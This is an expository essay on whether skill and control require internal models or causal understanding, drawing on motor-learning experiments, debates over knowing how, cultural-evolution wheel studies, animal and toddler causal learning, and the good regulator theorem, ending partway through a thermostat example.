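An experiment that Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi published in 1994 is hard to explain by remembered cases. People held the handle of a robot arm and reached for targets. The robot then began to push on the hand with a *force field*, a force that depended on the speed and direction of the movement. At first the pushes bent the reaches into hooks, but after several hundred reaches the movements were nearly straight again.

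Then the robot left out the force on some reaches without warning, and the hand veered off in roughly the opposite direction. If the robot usually pushes to the right and the arm has learned to push left by the same amount, the hand goes left when the robot stops pushing. People who had coped by stiffening their muscles wouldn't have shown this after-effect, so the nervous system must have been preparing for the force before it arrived. After-effects also appeared in a region where the participants had never felt the force, which means they hadn't simply memorised each reach.

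The usual explanation is that the nervous system contains *internal models*. A *forward model* predicts the arm's next state from its present state and a command to the muscles. It is an example of what computer scientists call a *transition model*, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the action taken. A forward model would also help people tell their own movements from outside events. An *inverse model* takes a desired movement and produces the command for it. If this explanation is right, ordinary reaching satisfies the representation reading of "require", even though hardly anyone could describe the forces involved.

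But an after-effect shows only that the commands have changed in a suitable way. Alkis Hadjiosif, John Krakauer and Adrian Haith argued in 2021 that the nervous system may adjust its policy directly, without using a prediction. They had people reach for a target under mirror-reversed feedback. If the cursor landed 2 cm to the right of the target, the hand was 2 cm too far to the left, so the next reach should have gone further right. The participants' automatic corrections went left and made the errors larger. A learner that just shifts its commands away from each visible error would make the same mistake, whereas one that chose its movements using an accurate forward model of the mirror would have corrected to the right.

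Hadjiosif and his colleagues accept that forward models exist and help the brain keep track of the body, but doubt that people use them to plan the next reach. The case for the representation reading is therefore still in dispute, but the force-field experiment is strong evidence for the information reading, because an observer could work out the robot's forces from the after-effects.

### Whether knowing how is a kind of knowing that

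Philosophers have debated a similar question. Gilbert Ryle argued in a 1945 lecture, and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), that *knowing how* to do something is different from *knowing that* something is true. His opponents held that a person acts intelligently by first considering some truth about how to act and then applying it. Ryle replied that people can also consider truths well or badly; someone might, for example, think of an irrelevant one. On the view he opposed, considering a truth well would require first considering another truth, and another before that, so nobody could ever begin.

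Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of early artificial intelligence, thought that explicit rules are for beginners. He and his brother Stuart described a learner driver who changes gear at a set speed because an instructor told her to, and an expert who changes gear without thinking about it. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they reported a demonstration in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers, presented at about one per second, while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan more than held his own. The adding can't have left him much attention for reasoning about the position, though a master also sees groups of pieces as single units and so has less to reason about.

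Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view in *Knowing How* (2001), starting from grammar. "She knows where to find a newspaper" means that she knows the answer to a question, namely that a newspaper can be found in some particular place. They thought "she knows how to swim" should work the same way and mean that she knows that some particular way of moving is a way for her to swim. Someone could know that much just by watching a swimmer, so Stanley and Williamson added that the learner must think of this way of moving practically, as something to do. They also denied that Ryle's regress gets started, because people can act on knowledge without first considering it, as when someone opens a door by turning the knob.

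Critics complain that "thinking of it practically" brings back the ability that the theory was meant to explain. But a ski instructor can know how to do a jump that she can no longer do, which is a problem for the view that knowing how is simply an ability.

The best-known medical case is Henry Molaison (H.M.), who could form almost no new lasting memories of events after brain surgery. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he had improved over three days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practising. Stanley and Krakauer replied in 2013 that H.M. still needed someone to tell him the task each time. They argued that skill combines factual knowledge, which starts and guides an action, with a trained precision of movement that isn't factual knowledge.

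"Moving like this is a way to swim" is a causal claim. So if Stanley and Williamson are right, every swimmer has causal knowledge, and skill satisfies something like the representation reading. They agree with Ryle that skill doesn't require explicit reasoning. If Ryle and Dreyfus are right, skill may require no more than behaviour that contains the right information. The experiments don't settle which view is right, because Stanley and Williamson could say that even the fielder knows that running like this is a way to catch the ball. Much of this dispute is about what to call knowledge.

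### Techniques nobody in the village could have invented

A fielder learns to catch through years of practice, but many of the most useful things people do were passed down from others who died long ago. Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025), in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, give the example of masa, a corn dough that indigenous American cultures make by a traditional method passed down without an explanation. Cooks heat the corn with lime or ash, which makes its niacin, a vitamin, available to the body. Many Europeans who adopted corn without this step got pellagra, the disease caused by a lack of niacin.

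Bows are another common example because their parts interact. A change to the string that makes the arrow faster may also increase vibration and make the bow worse overall. *Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses a study of what hunters among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, understand about their bows. The study suggested that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding.

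Two broad hypotheses explain how people came to have such things. On the *cognitive niche* hypothesis, humans are unusually good at planning and causal reasoning, and used these abilities to design their tools. On the *cultural niche* hypothesis, a bow is too complicated to design this way. People copy whatever works best, keep the occasional lucky improvement and pass it on, and after many generations they have an excellent bow that none of them understands.

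In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment, run in Lille, that imitated this history with generations of about twenty minutes each. Each student had to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and each weight could sit in any of 12 positions, which makes 20,736 possible wheels. Two properties determine the speed. Weights near the axle lower the *moment of inertia*, the wheel's resistance to being spun, and a centre of mass that starts high and towards the slope gives a better initial push. Improving one property can worsen the other to some degree, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also raises the moment of inertia.

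The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Each then took a test with ten pairs of wheels, choosing the faster wheel in each pair or answering "no difference". Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reported that the average speed rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. The average test score went from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47.

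Derex overstated the result when he told the magazine that the students "had no clue about why it works". They scored somewhat better than the 3.3 expected from guessing among three answers. They also tended to put the centre of mass at the axle or in the upper quadrant facing the slope, where it helps, rather than placing the weights at random. The anthropologist Olivier Morin, who wasn't involved, told Scientific American that an imperfect causal understanding isn't the same as none. The Lille experiment shows that the wheel can improve a great deal while understanding, as measured by that test, doesn't improve at all. This counts against the reasoning reading, but doesn't rule out that the students brought some causal intuitions with them.

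### Why the theories didn't help

In another 14 chains, each person could also write a theory for the next person, in under 340 characters. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding again barely changed.

The theories were mostly partial or wrong. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 got a theory about inertia, 17 got one about the centre of mass, 6 got both and 18 got something irrelevant. People who had read about inertia understood inertia better than those with no theory, but understood the centre of mass worse. The reverse was true of people who had read about the centre of mass.

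This may be because somebody who reads that the weights should be close to the axle mainly builds compact, balanced wheels, and so never sees what an unbalanced wheel would do. Among the students with no theory, those who happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same one-sided understanding. An inherited theory can therefore keep people from noticing what it leaves out, just as the tribe never sees a morning without its ritual. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration*, later found that inherited theories narrowed what people tried whether or not the theories were accurate.

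Some advice is less restrictive. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* compares passing on a finished solution with passing on a rule of thumb, and finds that people given the rule tried a greater variety of things. A rule such as "avoid white mushrooms" contains what an earlier person learned about where to look, whereas a single good solution gives the learner a good starting point but little idea of where to go next.

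### Did understanding rise after all?

François Osiurak's group in Lyon was writing an article in favour of *technical reasoning*, the ability to reason about physical objects without necessarily using words, when the Lille results came out. A few weeks later, as they describe in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they noticed that "no difference" had never been the right answer in the Lille test. Students who assumed that all three answers came up about equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time, and been wrong each time.

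So the Lyon group built their own wheel and wrote new tests. These had 24 questions, each with four options, and "no difference" was not among them. The group also tested controls who had never used the wheel. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, found that understanding rose over the generations along with the wheel's speed. The participants also did better than the controls and could apply what they had learned to other problems.

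The "no difference" answer would have made a rise harder to see, but it shouldn't have hidden one completely. Suppose students gave that answer a third of the time, and the share of their other answers that were correct rose from 50% to 65%. The overall score would still have risen from 33% to 43%, though a rise of that size could go unnoticed in a small experiment.

The group's 2022 study, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, limited or degraded the information that each person received from the previous one. The wheels still got faster, understanding still rose, and the designs in different generations tended to converge. If the wheels improved only through faithful copying, the poorer information should have severely hindered that improvement. The results fit the idea that people rebuild a good design from what they understand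 of it, but people might also find the same good settings by trial and error.

A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They measured understanding with the ten pairs of wheels from Lille, without the "no difference" option, and by grading each person's written theory from 0 to 4. Some participants had to explain their reasoning as they went, and others passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two, but neither change made much difference.

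The quality of the theories rose from the first generation to the fourth, then fell in the fifth, whose members knew that nobody would read what they wrote. People with better theories built faster wheels. Scores on the pairs rose only slightly, and weren't correlated with wheel speed or the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed, because people practise building wheels but are then tested on comparing them. Shanks and St John made much the same complaint about the sugar factory.

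The Gothenburg result also makes it unlikely that "no difference" was the main problem in Lille, since the researchers learned little about wheel-building from the same ten pairs even without it. The choice of questions probably mattered more. But better theories don't settle whether people understood the wheel either, because each person read the previous one's theory before writing a new one. A good sentence about weights and axles could pass down the chain and improve along the way, as the wheel did, without anyone having worked it out from scratch.

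Even if people who understand the wheels better also have faster ones, that is only a correlation. Their understanding might help them make the wheels faster, or they might learn more about wheels because they inherited a fast one. To find out whether the reasoning helps, an experiment has to change how people reason and measure whether wheel speed changes.

### Taking the pattern away

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex ran two online experiments with 900 people in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning* (2026). One group saw a simulated wheel and watched it roll. A second group saw only four sliders, with no mention of a wheel, but each setting earned what the corresponding wheel would have earned. A third group had the same sliders, with the payoffs shuffled at random among the settings. Each setting still earned the same amount every time, but participants could not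 use its payoff to predict what nearby settings would earn.

The chains improved in all three groups. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 40 pence, and in the first experiment the average rose by about 1.3 pence per generation with shuffled payoffs, 1.6 with the ordinary sliders, and 1.2 with the wheel.

Improvement without any pattern is easy to reproduce. If payoffs were spread evenly between 0 and 40 pence, one random setting would earn 20 on average, the best of five about 33, and the best of 25 more than 38. A chain of people who try new settings and keep the good ones will therefore improve. These chains improved more slowly because each person passed on only the last two settings, good or bad.

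Payoffs were about 11 pence higher with the ordinary sliders than with the shuffled ones, partly by luck, because people like symmetry and it happened to suit the task. In the first experiment, wheels with all four weights equally far out always rolled and earned 22.6 pence on average, while lopsided wheels usually failed to roll and averaged 8.4 pence. So Saral and colleagues ran a second experiment with one heavier weight and the opposite goal, to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible without getting stuck. Symmetry no longer raised payoffs, and the advantage of the ordinary sliders fell to about 4 pence, most of it from the first three generations. After that, the best settings lay close to ones where the wheel wouldn't roll at all, and a rough idea of which direction was better no longer helped much.

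Seeing the wheel made no measurable difference in either experiment. It did make people's first guesses lean the right way, but people with plain sliders soon caught up.

With the shuffled payoffs, then, a chain satisfies only the fact reading and a very thin version of the information reading. The people in it can know that a particular setting brings about a particular payoff and will do so again, but they can't have a theory of why, because the shuffled payoffs follow no underlying rule. Inherited technique can evidently improve on that basis alone, though more slowly.

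It is harder to say what the other groups were doing. Saral and colleagues call it causal reasoning, but they removed a pattern in the world for the third group rather than preventing a kind of thought. Someone who noticed that moving the top slider outwards had helped, and moved it a little further, would have benefited from the pattern without reasoning about anything.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes raises this difficulty with the Lyon group's position in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*. She observes that the group first treats causal understanding, causal reasoning and technical reasoning as the same thing, then later makes technical reasoning only one kind of causal reasoning. The group distinguishes technical reasoning from *associative learning*, which links observable events, by saying that technical reasoning involves unobservable things such as forces. Heyes asks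 whether it is also a special way of thinking or just ordinary thinking about physical objects. If it is ordinary thinking, the experiments show only that present-day Western adults use their general intelligence when they work with tools, and they provide little evidence about how tools came to improve.

She is equally critical of the other side, who define copying by whether the behaviour produced matches the behaviour observed, and don't ask how the match comes about. She also doubts that Western students are representative of people in general. Children in Vanuatu, for example, copy the steps of a demonstration more faithfully than American children do, including steps that don't contribute to the result.

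Saral and colleagues' use of plain sliders is relevant to her question. If technical reasoning were a special way of thinking about physical objects, and it helped people improve this wheel, the people who could see the wheel should have done better than those who had only the sliders.

### What people pass on when the world changes

Every wheel experiment kept the track and the wheel the same for all five generations. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues varied the conditions in a fishing game for 1,093 people, divided into 12 small cultures of six generations each. Players chose a bait, and each bait caught one kind of fish 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time. One kind of fish was worth more. The baits always worked the same way in half of the cultures, while in the other half the fish that each bait usually caught switched with every new generation.

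Each player read a message from the previous generation, fished, and could then edit the message for the next generation. The researchers passed on messages from successful players more often. They gave the players no reliable information about how well they were doing, and didn't mention that the baits might change, so nobody could deliberately design advice for a changing world.

In the stable cultures, 95.5% of the final messages mentioned a bait and only 23.6% mentioned a fish. In effect they were instructions, like a recipe for masa. In the changing cultures, 78.7% mentioned a fish, which gave the reader a goal but left the choice of bait to trial and error. The researchers had expected bait advice to disappear in the changing cultures, because the previous generation's best bait was now the worst, but 79.8% of the final messages still mentioned a bait. Most of these were causal claims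 of the form "this bait catches that fish", rather than instructions to use the bait.

Only the stable cultures got better at choosing bait over the generations. In the changing cultures, players worked out what caused what and told the next generation, but the baits had swapped again by the time anyone read the message.

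## Do animals and young children act on causes or on associations?

Unlike the players in the fishing game, who could write down which bait catches which fish, rats and toddlers can't report what they know, so researchers have to infer it from what they do. A rat that presses a lever for food may expect the press to bring food, or it may simply have learned to press whenever it sees a lever. Psychologists explain a great deal of behaviour by *associations*, learned links through which one thing calls up another, as when the sound of a key in the lock makes a dog expect its owner, but they disagree about how much such links can explain.

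### Skinner's pigeons

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in cages where food arrived at regular intervals whatever they did. Six of the eight developed odd routines. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between feeds, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner thought the birds had learned to repeat what they happened to be doing when food arrived. Suppose a bird spends 10% of its time turning, and food happens to arrive during a turn. If that leads it to turn 30% of the time, the next delivery is three times as likely to come during a turn, and the habit keeps growing.

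Later researchers doubted Skinner's account. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded the birds' movements through the whole interval between feedings. Early in training, the birds usually had their heads in the food opening just before food came. By Skinner's account that habit should have strengthened, but most of the birds ended up pecking in those seconds instead. Pecking is how pigeons normally feed, and William Timberlake and Gary Lucas argued in 1985 that much of the behaviour was ordinary food-seeking, brought on by regular feeding. Skinner's mechanism may still exist, but his experiment is weak evidence for it.

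### Spoiling the food and giving it away

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and others averse to the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. When the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced food, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the others.

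Nothing unpleasant had ever followed a press, so the rats couldn't have learned to stop from the results of pressing. The delivery robot with its table of values would keep pressing, because an illness that didn't follow a press would leave its value for pressing unchanged. The rats must have kept some record of which food the lever brought, and combined it with what they had since learned about that food. In one of the experiments they had received both foods alternately in the same sessions, so a general dislike of the box can't easily explain the difference.

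This *outcome devaluation* test is fairly good evidence for the representation reading of "require". But the rat may represent only a single link from press to food, much as the newer thermostat stores one number for how fast heating warms a room.

Another test keeps the food the same but changes the effect of pressing. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes it with two probabilities, P(O | A), the chance of outcome O when the animal acts, and P(O | no A), the chance when it doesn't. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a version in which the first press in any second has a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. The experimenters then add free pellets of the same kind, with the same 1-in-20 chance in every second without a press. Pressing now changes the chance of a pellet by 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

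When food also starts to arrive without a lever press, each press still produces food as often as before, so an animal that repeated whatever came before food would keep pressing. Goal-directed animals press less, but only on the lever whose food now also arrives without a press. If food becomes more likely without pressing than with it, they should stop even sooner. Balleine adds that people's judgements of how much their actions cause an outcome shift in the same way.

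An animal could pass this test without remembering what the lever brings. It could store one value for pressing and another for not pressing, and compare them, as the simple learner in the fisherman example did with the two bays. Its behaviour would reflect causal information, but it would still fail the devaluation test.

With enough practice, animals and people begin to fail both tests. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* notes that they respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. By then, the sight of the box triggers pressing regardless of the outcome. Yet inactivating the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, appears to make extensively trained rats goal-directed again immediately, so they apparently still had the knowledge but weren't acting on it. Balleine gives the example of a motorist who drives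 absent-mindedly until a police car appears in the mirror.

In 2009, Sanne de Wit and Anthony Dickinson reviewed how associations could produce goal-directed behaviour. On one theory, thinking of the food triggers the action that used to go with it. But *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* describes animal studies that found no sign that this triggering weakens when the food loses its value, so the theory can't explain the rats' restraint. The *associative-cybernetic model* offers a better explanation, in which seeing the lever prompts an urge to press, the urge brings the food to mind, and the food's current value strengthens or restrains the urge.

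Simple pairs of links may still not be enough. In an experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, the signal determined which response produced food for rats, and devaluing the food reduced only the response that produced it under the current signal. Every signal and every response had been paired with the food equally often, so the rats seem to have learned which response brings food under which signal.

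None of this requires the rat to distinguish a press that brings food from a press that merely goes with it.

### A tone the rat made itself

In *Causal reasoning in rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats can make that kind of distinction. Their experiment resembles the barometer example, with a light in place of the air pressure, a tone in place of the needle and sugar water in place of the storm.

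*Supporting Online Material for Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) describes the procedure. For six days, 32 rats had three kinds of trial in a box with no lever. In the first, a light (or, for some rats, a series of clicks) came on for ten seconds and a tone followed. In the second, sugar water followed the same light. In the third, a different sound, a noise, came on together with sugar water. The tone and the sugar water never followed the light on the same trial, so the rats had to connect the tone with the sugar water themselves.

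Then a lever appeared. Whenever one rat pressed it, the tone played for ten seconds. A partner in the next box heard the tone at the same moments, but its own lever did nothing. The researchers counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder during the tone.

A rat that had learned the causal graph, with one arrow from light to tone and another from light to food, should behave like the fisherman. A tone the rat didn't cause is evidence that the light has been on, which makes food likely, but a tone it made by pressing the lever is no evidence about the light. The rats did poke less during tones they had made than during tones they had not. For the noise, which had been paired directly with food, they poked about as much whether or not they had produced it, with no measurable difference.

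In a further experiment, some rats instead learned a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before food. In such a chain, making the tone should still lead to food, and these rats poked about as often whether or not they had made the tone. But that result comes from a period starting ten seconds after the tone ended, when food was due in the chain. While the tone was playing, rats that had made it poked less, and this drop didn't differ reliably between the two kinds of training.

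### What else might have kept the rats from the feeder

A rat pressing the lever may have less chance to put its nose in the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues answered that rats whose presses produced the noise still poked often, and that rats who controlled the tone pressed about as much as their partners, averaging 21 presses against 19. But those totals don't show how much the rats pressed during the tone. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated two of the experiments and recorded this. Conditions with more lever pressing during the tone had fewer visits to the feeder.

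Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour*, report that the Cardiff group also failed to reproduce the most important result. Making the tone should reduce visits only after training in which the light is a common cause, but in Cardiff it also reduced them after other training. Dwyer and Burgess mention a 2008 study by Blaisdell's group as a possible exception.

In *Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats*, Burgess, Dwyer and Honey (2012) reported evidence against the causal account. They first taught rats that the lever could produce the tone. If rats reason causally, this should have made the lever a better alternative explanation for the tone, so pressing it should have reduced visits to the feeder. But after this training, pressing had no effect on the number of visits.

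Both sides had counted behaviour in ten-second blocks. Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, used two-second blocks with 20 rats and also recorded when the rats walked to the far wall. They also found fewer visits to the feeder during self-made tones. But these rats had visited the feeder more than their partners in the ten seconds before pressing, and during the tone they were at the far wall at least as much as their partners. If the lever was keeping them from the feeder, it should also have kept them from the wall. If they had stopped expecting food, all their food-seeking should have declined, but they were still working the lever.

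Their explanation is that a hungry rat noses around for food and then grabs or bites something the size of prey, such as a lever. This means the original comparison has a confounder. Pairing the boxes gave both rats the same tones, but the rat that pressed the lever heard each tone at the height of a burst of food-seeking, while the other heard it at an arbitrary moment. The rat's motivation sets off the press and also affects where the rat goes next, so the press is not the intervention on the tone that it appears to be.

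Bowers and Timberlake tested only the common-cause training, so they can't show why Blaisdell's rats behaved differently after the other kinds of training. Three laboratories have now found the drop in visits. But the claim that rats reason causally rests on evidence that the drop depends on the causal graph, and that evidence is much less secure.

Rats can nevertheless combine facts they learned separately. In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, they learned to produce a harmless sound and later learned that the sound preceded something unpleasant. They then avoided making the sound, unless the unpleasant event had been devalued or the sound had stopped predicting it. The researchers concluded that causal reasoning, to the extent that such choices show it, can be built on associations.

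### How much could a powerful associative learner do?

Dwyer and Burgess appeal to Morgan's Canon, a rule from 1894 against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain its behaviour. The philosopher Marta Halina argues in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022) that researchers should stop treating association as the default explanation, because a strong enough form of it could let an animal pass the standard tests of causal reasoning.

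One such test is the *trap tube*, a clear tube with food inside and holes along it. The animal has to get the food out without losing it in a trap. Amanda Seed and colleagues reported in 2006 that seven of eight rooks learned one version and all seven then solved another. The rooks could have done this by avoiding any hole with a black disc at the bottom, so the researchers built two more tubes without that cue. No single visible cue worked for both new tubes. One rook, Guillem, solved them both.

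An *unlimited associative learner* can link new combinations of sights and actions, across gaps in time, and build on earlier learning. It learns when its predictions fail, and learns most from signals that have proved reliable. Rooks and crows handle objects constantly as they grow up. Unsupported objects always fall and solid ones never pass through each other, whereas a barrier can be any colour. A learner like this would therefore learn about support and solidity sooner than about colour, and apply that knowledge to a new tube. Halina would expect such a learner to succeed as Guillem did, but the failure of the other six rooks is harder to explain.

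Halina thinks association is itself a hypothesis about what causes the rooks' behaviour and should be judged against other hypotheses on the evidence, so she doesn't conclude that rooks only associate. She recommends studying animals' errors and limits as well as their successes. *The development of human causal learning and reasoning* (Goddu and Gopnik, 2024) describes one such error. After watching an experimenter wave two sticks, one visibly rigid and the other floppy, chimpanzees often choose the floppy one to rake in food and repeatedly try to use it.

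If a learner did apply the ideas of support and solidity to every new tube, it would have something very like a causal model of tubes, even if it had learned that model by association. It is then more useful to ask which changes the learner can predict the effects of. The chimpanzees' choice of stick shows that there is at least one change whose effects they can't predict.

### Toddlers who predict but don't act

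In 2010 Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues showed children a block that moved to a base, after which a toy connected to the base switched on. Two-year-olds learned to expect the toy to start. But when they had the chance to turn it on themselves, they didn't try moving the block to the base, whereas children who were almost four did.

Goddu and Gopnik describe a similar experiment in which a toy car ran into one of two blocks. An egg-shaped object lit up after the car hit one block but not after it hit the other. Two- and three-year-olds looked at the egg at the right moments, whether a person had pushed the car or it had moved by itself. The experimenter then asked, "Can you make the egg light up?" These children readily pushed the car into the correct block if they had seen a person do it, but not if the car had moved by itself. Four-year-olds pushed it into the correct block in both cases.

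In another experiment nobody pushed the car, but two- and three-year-olds still made the right move if the experimenter said that the car "makes it go". This suggests that the adult's push did more than show the children that the car was for pushing. Without the push or those words, the children had still seen enough to act and could do what the task required, but they apparently hadn't taken a sequence of events in the world as something they could use.

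The toddlers' caution is reasonable, because two things can go together without one causing the other, as a barometer's needle and the weather do. The four-year-old who pushes the car assumes that no hidden cause both moves the car and lights the egg. With toys, that assumption is usually right.

### Causes that don't depend on who acts

Goddu and Gopnik use such results to describe what is special about adult human understanding. They think it is *depersonalised*, meaning it doesn't depend on who acts, or on whether anyone does. A child first learns "I cause", then "they cause", and finally "it causes". They also call it *decontextualised*, because it applies outside the setting where the person learned it.

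Babies start far from this. If an experimenter ties a ribbon from a three-month-old's foot to a mobile, the baby soon learns which kicks move it. If the experimenter then ties the ribbon to the other foot, the baby has to learn again. By nine months infants copy other people's actions on objects to get the same effect, and by 14 months they copy with some judgement. If they see someone switch on a light box with her head because a blanket is trapping her hands, they use their own hands. On this account, children begin to learn causes from events that involve no agent at about four, as in the car experiment. Most of the evidence comes from children in rich Western countries, so the ages may differ elsewhere.

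Goddu and Gopnik argue that animals mostly stay with "I cause", meaning that they can learn what their own actions do but have trouble learning an intervention by watching events or other animals. Some imitation does occur, especially in primates. Goddu and Gopnik's standard for causal understanding is quite weak. They count all learning from reward as first-personal causal understanding, even in a dog that barks to go out whether or not anybody is there to open the door. By the devaluation test, such barking could be pure habit. It would then fit the information reading of "require", but not necessarily the representation reading.

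Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche* that an agent that can try things out often doesn't need to infer causes from passive observation. They add that many organisms thrive with only a limited ability to model the world.

Trial and error is harder when the effect is far away. *Agency at a distance* (2025) argues that animals use tools only as extensions of their bodies, whereas humans also use tools that act at a distance in space and time. It also argues that human causal thinking evolved along with these distance tools. A chimpanzee can feel its stick touch the food, but an archer whose arrow lands to the left has to work back from the effect to the cause, much as the arm's inverse model does.

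According to the article, regularities in the world limit what an archer has to learn. A small change in her aim moves the arrow only a little, and aiming further right makes it land further right. If two aims both hit the target, any aim between them will too. She can therefore improve after a few misses, whereas the people with shuffled sliders had to try each setting separately. People also need to simulate their actions mentally, according to the article, when the effects lie beyond the here and now, as with a snare that catches something overnight.

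## How much must a controller know about the thing it controls?

Mathematicians and engineers have tried to prove how much information a controller must contain to do its job. A controller can be an archer, who learns from where her arrows land, or a doorstop, which holds a door open without sensing or learning anything. Some of the theorems set requirements so weak that a doorstop meets them, while others set requirements for agents that can pursue almost any goal in their surroundings.

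### A rule that counts as a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that nobody can control a system well without a model of it. They hoped a proof would tell brain scientists what the brain must be doing. In one of their examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. The hunter's brain is the regulator, the bird and the gun are the system, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

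They measured success by the *entropy* of the outcome, which is a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0 bits. If two outcomes are equally likely, it is 1 bit. The best regulator, by this measure, is the one that makes the outcome most predictable. That isn't quite the same as success, because a hunter who missed every time would also score zero.

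Their theorem states that the action of the simplest of the best regulators is a deterministic function of the system's state, so the regulator does the same thing whenever the system is in the same state.

To prove this, suppose that in one state a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. If it instead always took the action whose outcome is more common overall, that outcome would become more common and the other rarer, which would lower the entropy. (Going from 60–40 to 70–30, for example, lowers it from 0.97 bits to 0.88.) So the original regulator wasn't the best. In a best regulator, then, all the actions taken in a given state must lead to the same outcome, so one can keep just one action for each state without changing any outcomes.

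Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system. They accepted that a regulator may do equally well without being a model, but considered such regulators unnecessarily complex.

A model by Conant and Ashby's definition can contain very little. A fisherman who stays in harbour every day keeps his boat safe whatever the weather. The outcome has zero entropy, and his rule assigns the same action to every kind of weather, so "always stay in harbour" counts as a model of the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that a deterministic rule could be constant, so its determinism is no meaningful evidence of a model.

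John Wentworth is harsher in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), where he suggests that the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen on any mathematics paper. He also found that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly, so a device that only copied its observations would count as a model too.

### What the fisherman has to write down

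Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator only clues to the system's state, and changed its goal from minimizing entropy to maximizing expected payoff. If a low barometer and an aching knee each indicate an 80% chance of a storm, the fisherman faces the same decision in both cases, and the simplest of the best policies treats them alike. His action then depends only on how likely the clues make a storm. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) separately extends the result to cases where chance affects the outcome.

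This still shows only that the fisherman behaves like someone who works out the chance of a storm and then decides. He may have nothing inside him that stands for a probability, and may just be following a list of rules: if the needle is low, stay; if his knee is sore, stay.

Wentworth gave the regulator a memory in order to get a model inside it. Suppose the fisherman sees the clues in the evening but has only a note to go on in the morning, and he wants to keep that note as short as possible. If his only job is fishing, which is worth the risk whenever the chance of a storm is below 20%, one word is enough. He writes "sail" whether the chance is 5% or 15%.

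Now suppose that in the morning someone may also ask him to tow a fragile barge, which is worth doing only if the chance of a storm is below 10%. The note must now distinguish 5% from 15%. If the morning's jobs can have any threshold, the shortest note that never leads him to a worse decision must encode the chance of a storm itself.

The general result requires four conditions. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive some information early and the rest later, and store no more of the early information than it needs. The later information must also be able to pose enough different problems that, for any two different sets of probabilities over the system's states, at least one problem has a different best answer under each. What the regulator stores is then equivalent to a set of probabilities over the system's states.

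This result comes close to the third of the four readings of "require", since the regulator contains something that represents the world. But the fisherman's note represents only the state of the weather, not what causes storms or what a storm would do to a barge. He needs to know what a storm would do to a barge to choose well in the morning, and the theorem doesn't specify what form that knowledge takes. The result also depends heavily on storage being scarce. With unlimited paper, he could copy down every clue he saw and work out the chance later, if he ever needed it.

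### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Many simple robots and simulated creatures steer, feed or balance themselves with no model that anyone can find. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proved a version of the theorem that also covers these cases by redefining what it means to have a model.

The "good set" contains the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set includes a group of combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

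Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls to 19 degrees, switches it off when the room reaches 21, and leaves it unchanged at 20. If the room gains one degree per minute with the heater on and loses one with it off, the system cycles forever through four combinations of heater setting and temperature: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

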